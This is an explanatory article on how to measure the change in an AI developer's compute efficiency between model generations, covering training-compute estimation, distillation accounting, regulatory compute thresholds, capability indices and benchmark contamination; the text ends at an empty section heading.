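# How stable a developer's compute efficiency is from one AI model generation to the next

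## What it means for a developer's compute efficiency to drift

An AI developer's compute efficiency is the capability it gets from a given amount of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. Compute efficiency rises when a developer finds a better model design, a better training method or better data. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, yet it does better on a range of tests, including one of PhD-level science questions (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026).

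If we know how a developer's earlier models performed and how much compute they took, we can estimate how capable its next model will be from the compute used for it. The reliability of that estimate depends on how much the developer's efficiency has changed since the last model, and on whether such changes are regular enough to allow for in advance. For example, a developer whose efficiency triples with every release is much easier to predict than one whose efficiency doubles, then rises thirteenfold, then stays flat, even though their total gains after three releases are almost the same.

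### Scaling laws and the sideways shift

The old relation is a scaling law: an observed regularity by which performance improves smoothly as training compute grows, other things being equal. An illustration in round numbers comes from the chief executive of Anthropic, Dario Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay of early 2025. A model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. Performance goes up in equal steps while spending goes up in equal ratios. On a suitable capability scale this makes a straight line:

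S = a + b × log₁₀(C)

S is the score and C is the training compute. The scaling slope b is the gain in score for each tenfold increase in compute (20 points in Amodei's illustration), and a sets the height of the line, which depends on the recipe. Amodei measures compute in dollars, so cheaper chips also raise the line. Measuring it in operations removes the effect of hardware prices.

A percentage cannot rise by 20 points forever, so researchers either transform benchmark scores before fitting a line or use pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), writes that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training. But loss does not measure the effects of reinforcement learning, the later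 stage in which models learn, among other things, to solve science problems and write code.

A better recipe puts the developer on a higher line. One can read the gap between the old line and the new one vertically, as extra points at the same compute, or horizontally, as compute saved at the same score. The horizontal reading is the compute-efficiency multiplier: how many times more compute the older recipe would need to match a model made with the newer one. It is usually the handier of the two, because ten points on one test mean something different from ten points on another, while a factor of three in compute at least has the same units everywhere. If the two lines have the same slope, the multiplier follows from the difference in height:

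M = 10^((a_new − a_old) / b)

With a slope of 20 points, a new line 10 points above the old one gives a multiplier of 10^0.5, or about 3.2. A multiplier below 1 means that the new recipe is worse.

Amodei reports that frontier companies regularly find improvements of this kind, often small ones of about 1.2x, sometimes 2x, and occasionally 10x. The gains multiply, so four of 1.2x and one of 2x come to about 4x if they do not overlap. The research group Epoch AI describes the result as effective compute, which is the training compute times the multiplier and is meaningful only relative to a named recipe. For example, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, using a recipe three times as efficient as the old one, has an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP relative to the old recipe.

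All this assumes that the lines are parallel, and they may not be. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a mixture-of-experts design, where only part of the model processes each piece of text, might be worth 1.1x in a training run of 10²⁰ FLOP and 4x in one of 10²⁵. Epoch AI cites a measured case, in which moving from the LSTM, an older kind of network, to the transformer, which nearly all language models now use, gave a gain of 6.3x at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26x at 3 × 10¹⁶. Those runs are tiny by present standards, so the exact figures do not carry over to modern models, but they are reason enough to state a multiplier together with the compute at which it applies.

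Developers can measure their own multipliers much better than outsiders can, and occasionally one publishes the result. In *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), Meta reports that it fitted a scaling law to a series of small models trained with its new pretraining recipe and concluded that it could match its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with "over an order of magnitude less compute". That is a multiplier of more than 10 between two successive recipes from one developer. The figure covers pretraining only, and because it comes from small models, it holds at full size only if the new recipe's advantage stays about the same as models get larger.

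### From one generation to the next, and from generations to years

A family is a developer's series of models, such as Meta's Llama. A generation is one release in that family, such as Llama 2, and often includes several sizes made with broadly the same recipe. These sizes should therefore lie on or near one line, which makes the generation the natural unit for measuring change. Drift is the change in a developer's compute efficiency between generations, given as a multiplier.

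Generations do not arrive at even intervals, so comparing them takes a yearly rate:

yearly rate = M^(12 / months between generations)

A multiplier of 3 over 18 months is equivalent to 3^(12/18), or about 2.1x, a year. The same multiplier over six months is equivalent to 9x a year. Dividing the multiplier by the number of years gives a close answer for 3x over 18 months, at 2x a year, but the error is much larger for 10x over 18 months. Division gives 6.7x a year, while the true rate is 4.6x, since 4.6 × 4.6^0.5 is roughly 10.

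The choice of dates can matter as much as the multiplier. Llama 4 Maverick came out in April 2025 and Muse Spark in April 2026, so a tenfold gain between them is a rate of 10x a year. But Meta says it rebuilt its pretraining over nine months, and the same gain over that period is a rate of about 21x a year. The rate based on release dates is more useful for forecasting when models will appear, while the nine-month rate better reflects how fast the research went.

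A yearly rate also makes progress look steadier than it may have been. OpenAI recently published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) find that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Because this trend tracks loss by date, it combines the effects of larger training runs and better recipes, so it doesn't give a figure for drift. But a forecaster who assumed OpenAI's earlier pace would continue could have badly underestimated how fast the loss would fall.

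### Three explanations for one surprising score

Drift is only one possible reason for a model to do better than its compute led people to expect. The developer may always have been more efficient than its rivals. Its average efficiency advantage over other developers at the same time and compute is called the developer effect. Or the model may simply have turned out well. The differences in efficiency that remain between models after accounting for developer, date and compute are called the model scatter.

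Take an invented developer, Alder, and an open-ended capability scale on which every tenfold increase in compute adds 20 points. Other developers' models score 10 at 10²³ FLOP, 30 at 10²⁴ and 50 at 10²⁵, and to keep the sums easy these rivals make no progress. Alder's new model takes 10²⁵ FLOP and scores 60. It performs like a rival's model with 3.2 times the compute. Each of the three explanations fits that score, but they go with different histories and lead to different forecasts:

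| Explanation | Alder's older models, at 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP | Smaller model of the new generation, at 10²⁴ | New model, at 10²⁵ | Best guess for the following generation, at 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer effect | 20 and 40 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| Drift | 10 and 30 | 40 | 60 | 80, or 90 if the gain repeats |
| Model scatter | 10 and 30 | 30 | 60 | 70 |

If Alder has a standing advantage, its own old line already predicted 60, so the result surprises only someone who used its rivals' line. Drift and scatter are harder to tell apart, because Alder's past looks the same in both cases. The smaller model's score distinguishes them here, but only because the invented scores contain no other noise. Real scores are noisier, and the same luck can affect two model sizes from one generation.

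Drift compares a developer's compute efficiency with its own past, while the developer effect compares it with other developers' at the same time. The two can move in opposite directions because the field as a whole gets several times more efficient each year. If Alder improves by 2x a year while its rivals improve by 3x, its drift is strongly positive, but its developer effect shrinks by a factor of 2.25 in two years. A developer that exactly keeps pace with the field drifts at the field's rate and has a constant developer effect.

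In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared the scores of 809 language models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They divided the differences in scores among compute, release period, developer and a remainder specific to each model. They measured scores in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, after correcting for guessing. On this scale, tenfold more compute adds 0.79, so dividing a developer's effect by 0.79 gives its efficiency multiplier as a power of ten. DeepSeek's effect is 0.28, which makes it appear 10^(0.28/0.79), or 2.3, times as efficient as small developers. Microsoft appears about 60 times as efficient, probably in part because of its Phi models, which Epoch AI cites as a good example of what synthetic training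 data can do. The estimate doesn't count the compute used to produce that data.

Progress shared by all developers raised compute efficiency 7.5-fold between the first and last periods of the study. Models differed by more than this even after accounting for developer, period and compute. Among models from the ten main developers, one at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. If those differences follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the standard deviation is a factor of about 4, so a single model that looks three times as efficient as expected is not unusual.

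For two successive flagship models, 41x is probably too pessimistic, because models specialised or fine-tuned for particular tasks add to the spread. Mertens and colleagues also gave each developer one fixed effect for the whole period, so, as they point out, any change in a developer's advantage ends up in the remainder. Some of the apparent scatter in their results is therefore drift.

### Thresholds and other claims to check

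Drift in compute efficiency matters in practice because laws and proposed treaties use training compute as a proxy for a model's capability. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, examine how countries could check that nobody trains a model above an agreed amount of compute, and count algorithmic progress among the core difficulties. As algorithms improve, a fixed FLOP threshold corresponds to greater capability each year. If efficiency triples annually, then after two years a model trained with 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP can do what once took 10²⁶. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, concludes that governments would have to keep lowering the threshold, and that computing clusters too small to monitor would eventually matter.

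This has already begun to happen. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released this year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). Anthropic had earlier backed 10²⁶ as a starting point for regulation, but since June it has proposed 10²⁵. If efficiency triples each year, the lower threshold offsets about two years of progress. McCandlish also said that it may cover more of Anthropic's models than of most rivals', because the company believes it trains more efficiently. That belief is a claim about Anthropic's developer effect, which the company cannot test because it cannot see its rivals' compute.

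The same arithmetic can help check whether a developer's account of a model is plausible. When DeepSeek reported that its V3 model had cost about $6 million to train, many people thought this broke with everything known about training costs. Amodei answered that the cost of a given capability was falling about 4x a year and that V3 was perhaps 2x behind the leading American models. On those figures, V3 would have been exactly on trend if it cost one-eighth as much as American models developed a year earlier. Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek, and he called the 4x figure a guess. If the rate were 2x a year instead, the expected saving would be fourfold rather than eightfold, and the same training cost would start to look like it needed explaining, perhaps by an unusually good training recipe, help from another company's model, or compute left out of the reported figure.

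## Counting the training compute of each generation

Checking a claim like DeepSeek's starts with how much compute the training run took. Developers seldom publish that figure, but the makers of open-weight models often publish two others: how many parameters the model has (the numbers that training adjusts) and how many tokens, or word fragments, it trained on. Together they give a good estimate:

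C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, counting a text again each time the developer reuses it. The European Commission (2025) gives the same formula in its guidelines on the EU's AI Act, which sets extra obligations for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

The 6 is the number of operations that training performs per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, the model reads a token and uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. Training then works backwards through the model to find how to reduce the error in its predictions. This backward pass involves two calculations, each about as large as the forward pass. One finds how the error depends on each parameter, so that training can adjust the parameter. The other finds how the error depends on each layer's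 inputs, so that the calculation can continue into the layer before. Together they add 4 operations, for a total of 6. Generating text needs only the forward pass, so it takes 2 operations per parameter for each token.

For a mixture-of-experts model, N is the number of active parameters, meaning those used for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active. Using 671 billion in the formula would overstate its training compute by a factor of 18 and understate its compute efficiency by the same factor.

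The 6N formula leaves out attention, the step in which a model compares each token with those before it, because the comparisons use no parameters. Engineers at DeepSeek made a fuller count for texts of 4,096 tokens (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*). Their count is 1% above 6N for the Llama model with 405 billion parameters, 13% above for DeepSeek-V3, 23% above for DeepSeek-V2 and 9% below for a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters. When the formula errs in the same direction for two generations, much of the error cancels, so 6N overstates the growth in compute per token from V2 to V3 by only 9%.

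### DeepSeek-V3 counted two ways

DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The other way to estimate compute starts from the hardware:

C = GPU-hours × 3,600 × peak operations per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the training run achieves. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a pre-training time of 2.664 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. Zhao and colleagues report that each chip averaged 385 trillion operations per second in a test of V3's training, or 39% of a peak of about 989 trillion. Multiplying this average speed by the total chip time gives 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 12% more than the first estimate. Attention accounts for nearly all of the difference, since multiplying the engineers' count per token, which includes attention, by 14.8 trillion tokens also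 gives 3.7 × 10²⁴.

This agreement between the hardware and parameter-based estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two aren't independent. DeepSeek's utilisation figure matches the number of tokens each chip processed per second multiplied by the estimated operations per token, so the hardware estimate already contains the parameter-based one. The agreement does check the number of tokens. At the reported speed of 272.8 billion tokens a day, 2,048 chips would need 54 days to process 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to the reported 2.66 million GPU-hours. Even this check may be partly circular, because the reported total is exactly 14.8 times DeepSeek's figure of 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens. The company may have calculated the total from a typical rate instead of adding up the hours used.

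An outsider who knows the GPU-hours but not the utilisation has to guess it. For V3, a guess of 30% gives 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and a guess of 50% gives 4.7 × 10²⁴. An estimate can also go wrong by using the peak speed for the wrong number format. DeepSeek did much of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which the chip handles about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, but it states utilisation as a share of the 16-bit peak. Multiplying 39% by the 8-bit peak therefore gives twice the correct compute.

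*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) compared hardware-based and parameter-based estimates for 23 models and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. It recommends that developers report both estimates and that regulators use their geometric mean. For measuring drift, using the same method for both generations is usually better, because any error shared by the two generations' estimates then cancels.

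### How an error in compute becomes an error in drift

If both generations follow lines with slope b, one can write the compute-efficiency multiplier in terms of each model's score and compute:

M = 10^((S_new − S_old) / b) × C_old / C_new

The multiplier is the increase in compute that the old recipe would have needed to reach the new score, divided by the increase that the developer actually made. An error in either compute figure therefore directly affects the multiplier.

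Suppose two successive models each have a recorded training compute of 10²⁴ FLOP, and the newer one scores 6 points more on a scale where tenfold compute adds 20. The efficiency multiplier is then 10^(6/20), or about 2. But if the newer model actually took 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the multiplier is about 1 and the training recipe hasn't improved. Recording only half of the new model's compute therefore looks the same as a twofold efficiency gain, while making that mistake with the old model would hide a twofold gain.

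Converting the multiplier to a yearly rate can enlarge the error. If releases are six months apart, a twofold undercount becomes a fourfold error in the yearly rate. The European Commission accepts compute estimates with a 30% margin of error, which is reasonable for deciding whether a model is near a legal threshold. But errors of that size can compound when two generations are compared. If one generation's figure is 30% too high and the next one's is 30% too low, the multiplier is wrong by a factor of almost 1.9.

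### Compute outside the final run

Much larger errors come from compute that never enters the formula. A reasonable principle is to count whatever shaped the model's parameters or its training data, and to leave out whatever only taught the researchers something. That leads to these rules:

| Compute outside the final run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a teacher model | Give the total with and without it; always count the outputs the teacher generated |
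| Training the larger model that the developer pruned | Add it in full |
| Generating synthetic data | Count everything generated, including what the developer discarded |
| Earlier training of a reused checkpoint | Add it in full |
| Reinforcement learning | Count the model's attempts as well as the updates; if the developer discloses neither, compare base models |
| Failed runs and experiments | Leave them out |

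In distillation, a developer trains a small model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher). Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that a full count of the compute includes the student's training, the teacher's training and the teacher's generation of the outputs. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with 3% of the training compute. That is roughly a 33-fold reduction in compute for a slightly weaker model, but it leaves out BERT's own training. DistilBERT's full total is higher than BERT's because it includes that training.

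Both totals are useful. A developer that already has a strong teacher can train another student with little additional compute, so the lower total may be the better guide to its next small model. It is little help in predicting the next large model, for which there may be no stronger teacher. The European Commission's guidelines leave out the teacher's training altogether, so a figure that follows them can be far too low for measuring drift.

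Comparing only models trained from scratch avoids the problem. Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) did this in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, a study of 92 models that kept base models and excluded fine-tuned and merged ones. They also excluded mixture-of-experts models, which would rule out DeepSeek-V3. The base model is the safer choice for V3 too, because DeepSeek improved V3's reasoning after pre-training by distilling from one of its R1 reasoning models. The published total of 2.788 million GPU-hours includes only 5,000 for all of post-training and does not include R1's own training.

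Generating synthetic data takes 2 operations per parameter of the generating model for each token. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it should count the compute for all 100, as the European Commission requires unless the data is public. Generation makes up a larger share of the total for small models. Suppose a model with 400 billion parameters generates a trillion tokens, which takes 8 × 10²³ FLOP. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, so leaving out generation would omit more than half of the total compute. For a 405-billion-parameter model trained on the same data, it would omit about 2%.

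Few developers disclose enough to make this correction. The research paper *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is unusually detailed, listing about 3,500 GPU-hours for generating training tasks and environments, plus $2,800 in fees for closed models. One can convert the GPU-hours into FLOP, but not the fees, because the closed models' sizes are unknown. When a developer says it used generated data without giving amounts, its compute figure is a minimum.

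A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model that a developer can train further. If a new release adds 5 trillion tokens to a checkpoint that had already seen 15 trillion, D is 20 trillion. Using only the new 5 trillion would make compute efficiency appear four times higher than it is. Developers can also enlarge a model before continuing to train it. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) lists this among the ways a model could escape a compute threshold. The total training compute is the sum of 6ND over all stages, using the model's size and the number of tokens processed in each stage.

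Reinforcement learning doesn't fit the formula well, because the model generates many attempts at a task and learns from how well they turn out. Generating the attempts can take much more compute than learning from them. In AlphaGo Zero, a system that learned the board game Go by playing itself, choosing each move took about 500 times as much compute as training on it, according to figures from Erben and colleagues.

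Other post-training sometimes uses so little compute that it can be ignored. The same researchers estimate that direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP for Tülu 405B, whose pre-training took 4 × 10²⁵. But they also cite DeepSeek-R1, where training for reasoning added about 20%. Epoch AI finds too little public data on post-training compute to establish a trend, so comparing base models is often the only way to keep unknown amounts of post-training compute out of the multiplier.

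Failed runs and experiments can take more compute than the final run. Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, describe the final run as the last step in a long process of exploration. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) puts the compute for developing a model at 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run, with a median estimate of 2.2. DeepSeek's published total excludes earlier research and experiments. This is the right choice for measuring drift, because the multiplier compares the compute two recipes need once a developer has found them. However, a rising multiplier can overstate how much the total compute needed for progress has fallen. If a developer's total went from 1.2 to 4 times its final run, its efficiency gain would be 3.3 times smaller when measured on total compute than on the final run alone.

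### Minitron 4B and its missing parent

Nvidia's Minitron 4B shows how much these rules can change a result. Mertens and colleagues list its training compute as 10^21.4 FLOP, compared with 10^23.1 for Google's older Flan-UL2, which scores similarly on MMLU-Pro. From these two models, they conclude that the compute major developers need to score 15% on that test has fallen about 50-fold.

Nvidia made Minitron 4B from an existing model, Nemotron-4 15B, which has 15.6 billion parameters and was trained on 8 trillion tokens. As *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2024) describes, Nvidia removed the model's least important parts to leave about 8 billion parameters, then retrained the result to imitate the original. It pruned and retrained again to reach 4.19 billion parameters. The paper lists 94 billion training tokens for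 the 4B model, and 6 × 4.19 billion × 94 billion is 2.4 × 10²¹, or 10^21.4. The dataset's figure therefore covers only the last round of distillation.

Adding the missing compute changes the result completely. The second row below assumes that training the 8B model also took 94 billion tokens, as the paper lists, and that Nemotron-4 15B was the teacher both times.

| Compute included for Minitron 4B | Total FLOP | Gain over Flan-UL2 |
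|---|---|---|
| Last round of distillation | 2.4 × 10²¹ | about 50x |
| Both rounds, with the teacher's outputs | 1.3 × 10²² | about 10x |
| Both rounds and the parent's training | 7.6 × 10²³ | about 0.17x |

When the parent's compute is included, the gain disappears, and Minitron took six times as much compute as Flan-UL2. An experiment by Muralidharan and colleagues shows why leaving out the parent is misleading. They trained a 4B model from random starting values with the same compute as a pruned and distilled one. It scored 24% on MMLU, a four-choice test on which guessing gives 25%. The pruned and distilled model scored 38%, and 42% when they pruned in two steps. So 10^21.4 FLOP is enough to make a model like Minitron only if the developer already has a model like Nemotron.

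The last row doesn't prove that efficiency fell, either. Nvidia's parent model was much more capable than a score of 15% requires, and the company could use it for other purposes. Pruning saves compute for a developer that wants several sizes. Muralidharan and colleagues calculate that making the 15B, 8B and 4B models this way takes 1.8 times less compute than training all three from scratch. A fair measure of the fall in compute since Flan-UL2 would use the smallest model trained from scratch that reaches the same score. Mertens and colleagues estimate that Nvidia is roughly 60 times more efficient than small developers, but the undercount probably inflates that figure too.

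The European Commission tells developers to count the compute used to train any weights they reuse, but lets them leave out the compute used to train a parent model in distillation. Minitron took its starting weights from Nemotron-4 15B and was also distilled from it, so the European rules don't settle whether to count Nemotron-4 15B's training compute.

### Grading the evidence

Errors in the compute figures carry over directly to the multiplier, so each figure should have a grade for the evidence behind it. Grade A is for models whose developer has published both the parameter count (active parameters, for a mixture of experts) and the number of training tokens. For these models, 6ND is usually within about 25% of the final run's compute, judging by DeepSeek's fuller counts. A grade A figure can still leave out the compute used to train a teacher or parent model, as Minitron's does.

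Grade B is for models with published GPU-hours and chip type but no token count, so the utilisation has to be a guess. The average gap of 1.4x that Erben and colleagues found is a reasonable allowance for error. If two successive generations have independent errors of that size, the multiplier is typically off by about 1.6x, and a measured gain of 2x could easily be a true gain of 1.2x or 3.2x.

Grade C is for third-party estimates of the parameters or tokens. These are often the only figures available for closed models, and for open-weight developers such as Mistral that have left many token counts unpublished. Mertens and colleagues took figures for 16 models from the website LifeArchitect.ai and warn that these figures are very uncertain. Leaving those models out didn't change their broad findings, because hundreds of others remained. But an estimate of drift may depend on just two models,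 so if either has only a grade C figure, the multiplier is at best a rough guess.

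## Scoring different generations on one capability scale

The multiplier depends as much on the gain in score as on the two compute figures, and that gain is meaningful only if both generations are scored on the same scale. This is difficult because benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions and tasks, tend to saturate within one to three years, as Epoch AI notes. On a saturated benchmark, the best models all score too close to the maximum to be told apart. A harder benchmark can distinguish new models, but older ones may score close to zero on it.

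### From one benchmark to a stitched index

The simplest scale is one benchmark that both generations have taken, with scores converted to log-odds:

S = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the share of correct answers after correcting for guessing. On a four-choice test, where guessing gives 25%, p = (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75. An accuracy of 70% gives p = 0.6 and S = 0.41.

Log-odds have no ceiling, but they magnify small differences near the top of a test. Mertens and colleagues found a slope of 0.79 per tenfold increase in compute on MMLU-Pro. At that slope, going from 50% to 51% is equivalent to using 1.12 times as much compute, while going from 98% to 99% is equivalent to almost 8 times as much. A few lucky answers near the top could therefore look like a large efficiency gain. A score at or below chance has no log-odds.

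Combining several benchmarks into one weighted score reduces the effect of luck on any one of them. Principal component analysis chooses the weights so that the first component captures as much of the variation between models as possible, and each later component captures as much as possible of what remains. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) applied this method to 77 base models from 21 families, using eight benchmarks. The first component, roughly a weighted average of all the scores, explained nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three explained about 97%. Within each family, the first component rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, as the formula for the multiplier requires.

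Ruan and colleagues also express each model's capability as effective compute relative to Llama 2. Dividing this by the model's actual training compute gives the multiplier.

This method needs a score for nearly every model on every benchmark, so adding a harder test means running all the old models again. The component is a weighted sum of ordinary scores, so it stops rising once the benchmarks saturate. According to Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, the leading component is largely a proxy for model size. It can still reflect a better recipe, since two models of the same size get different values if their scores differ. But it gives the most weight to the benchmarks that improve most with size, so it may understate the gains from a recipe that mainly improves other skills.

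A stitched index can compare models that took different tests. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe. It assumes that

score = sigmoid(slope × (capability − difficulty))

where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Solving for capability gives

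capability = difficulty + log-odds / slope

The index is therefore the log-odds scale with a different conversion for each benchmark. Suppose an old model scores 70% on a benchmark with difficulty 120 and slope 0.1, and a new model scores 30% on one with difficulty 150 and the same slope. Their capabilities are 128.5 and 141.5, a difference of 13 points. The two models can be compared without sharing a benchmark because other models were scored on both benchmarks.

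Slopes differ a lot between benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two equally difficult ones, ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) and WeirdML (slope 0.08). A model needs about 13 more index points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, but about 35 on WeirdML. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models of similar capability, while WeirdML remains useful over a wider range of capability.

Ho and colleagues estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They used no information about compute or release dates. This matters for measuring drift because an index that assumed a relation between compute and capability could not give independent evidence about it.

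The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI currently sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. This choice doesn't affect the multiplier as long as the scaling slope is in the same units. But Epoch AI refits the index as new results arrive, so the scores for both generations and the slope should come from the same version.

When one benchmark saturates, the index loses only the information from that benchmark. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. Ho and colleagues think they overestimate the difficulty of new benchmarks because few models do well on them yet. Epoch AI also acknowledges in *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* that its coverage of small models is patchier. The smaller models in an open-weight family, which help to establish its scaling slope, may therefore have unreliable index scores or none.

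*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises a more basic objection, that modelling assumptions determine the intervals on such an index. In support of this, Ho and colleagues found that a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted the scores about as well as their sigmoid. The choice of scale has little effect on the multiplier if the older family includes models on either side of the new one's score, because one can then read the required compute from their results, and any reasonable scale gives nearly the same answer. It matters much more when the new model outperforms the whole older family, because the estimate then relies on extending the older family's trend line.

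For open-weight families, it is usually best to run the same unsaturated benchmarks on every base model, with the same prompts, and use the log-odds of the scores or their first principal component. The index is more useful for closed models and for generations too far apart to share a good test.

### Comparing base models with base models

Ruan and colleagues used only base models in their main analysis to avoid the complications of instruction tuning. Mixing base and post-trained models can cause a larger error than any choice of scale. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), by Anson Ho and Arden Berg, indicates how large this error can be. Reasoning models receive extra reinforcement learning and work through a problem at length before answering. Ho and Berg fitted a curve of score against pretraining compute for OpenAI's GPT models, then used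 it to estimate how much more compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

The estimate was about 9x on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. Across GPQA and two mathematics benchmarks, including the hardest problems in MATH, the central estimate was about 10x, within a range of 1x to 100x. The reasoning models probably used less than 20% more training compute than the models they came from.

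If a developer's pretraining efficiency doubles between generations, comparing the old base model with a new reasoning model could show a 20-fold gain instead. If the generations are 18 months apart, efficiency would appear to grow 7.4x a year rather than 1.6x.

Part of the gain comes from longer thinking when the model answers, rather than from training efficiency. Using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, Ho and Berg estimate that reasoning training and longer thinking contribute about equally, which makes each worth roughly 3x if the total is 10x. Thinking uses extra compute for every answer, and it increased Claude 3.7 Sonnet's output by 10 to 20 times. When no base models are available, switching off thinking in both generations removes the gain from longer thinking but not the gain from reasoning training.

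These figures are rough because Ho and Berg had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model came from. They also had too few results to make estimates for Qwen or DeepSeek, so removing a factor of 10 from a Qwen model's apparent gain means applying an estimate based on OpenAI and Anthropic models.

### Contamination and practice

Even two base models may have been prepared differently for a test. The best-known problem is contamination, in which a model's training data includes benchmark questions, so it can remember answers instead of working them out. Contamination doesn't require exact copies. *Soft contamination* examines training texts that match a benchmark question in content but share none of its wording.

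Developers can search their own data for both kinds. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) checked 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items for identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning. Outsiders rarely have the training data, so they need indirect checks.

Ho and colleagues tested whether optimising for benchmarks inflates capability scores by calculating capabilities separately from benchmarks on which major developers had reported results and from benchmarks on which they had not. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, a difference small enough to be chance. But a bias of that size would matter when measuring how compute efficiency drifts between generations. On the paper's scale, tenfold compute adds about 0.39 units in the Llama families, so 0.12 units is equivalent to about doubling the compute. The bias would cancel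 only if it were the same in both generations. Epoch AI also cites some evidence that open-weight developers optimise for benchmarks more aggressively than others.

Training a model on tasks like those in a benchmark can raise its score even when the training data isn't contaminated with test questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. For example, Alibaba included instruction data in Qwen 1.5's pretraining, and Meta chose Llama 3's data mixture partly based on benchmark performance.

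To measure the effect, the researchers took 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and calculated their training compute as 6ND. They divided the models into those trained before and after November 2023. They estimated that, at equal compute, the newer models scored on average 7 percentage points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems.

Every model then received the same extra training before being tested again. The training used about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other benchmarks for multiple-choice tests, and about 600,000 worked examples for mathematics. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and some that had scored at chance made double-digit gains. The newer models' lead on MMLU and GSM8K disappeared.

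| Benchmark | Newer models' lead before extra training (points) | Lead after it (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | less than 1 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | less than 1 |
| GPQA | 1.4 | less than 1 |
| MuSR (reasoning) | 1.5 | less than 1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| MATH, hardest level | 1.6 | 1.3 |

Two-thirds of the lead remained on MMLU-Pro and four-fifths on MATH, and both leads were still statistically significant. The practice questions may have suited these tests less well. MMLU-Pro has ten answer choices, while most of the practice questions had four. When the researchers cut MMLU-Pro to four choices, the lead fell from 4.9 points to 1.6 and was no longer significant.

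Two further experiments support this explanation. In the first, the researchers gave the extra training only to copies of the older models. The copies outscored the originals by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, much like the newer models' lead. The second used HellaSwag and ARC, two tests of commonsense and science. In their usual format, a model's answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question, and newer models had no significant lead. When the researchers rewrote the same questions with lettered choices, newer models led by 11 to 12 points. Memorised answers would probably have helped in both formats, so the newer models seem to have become better at multiple choice.

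### What practice does to measured drift

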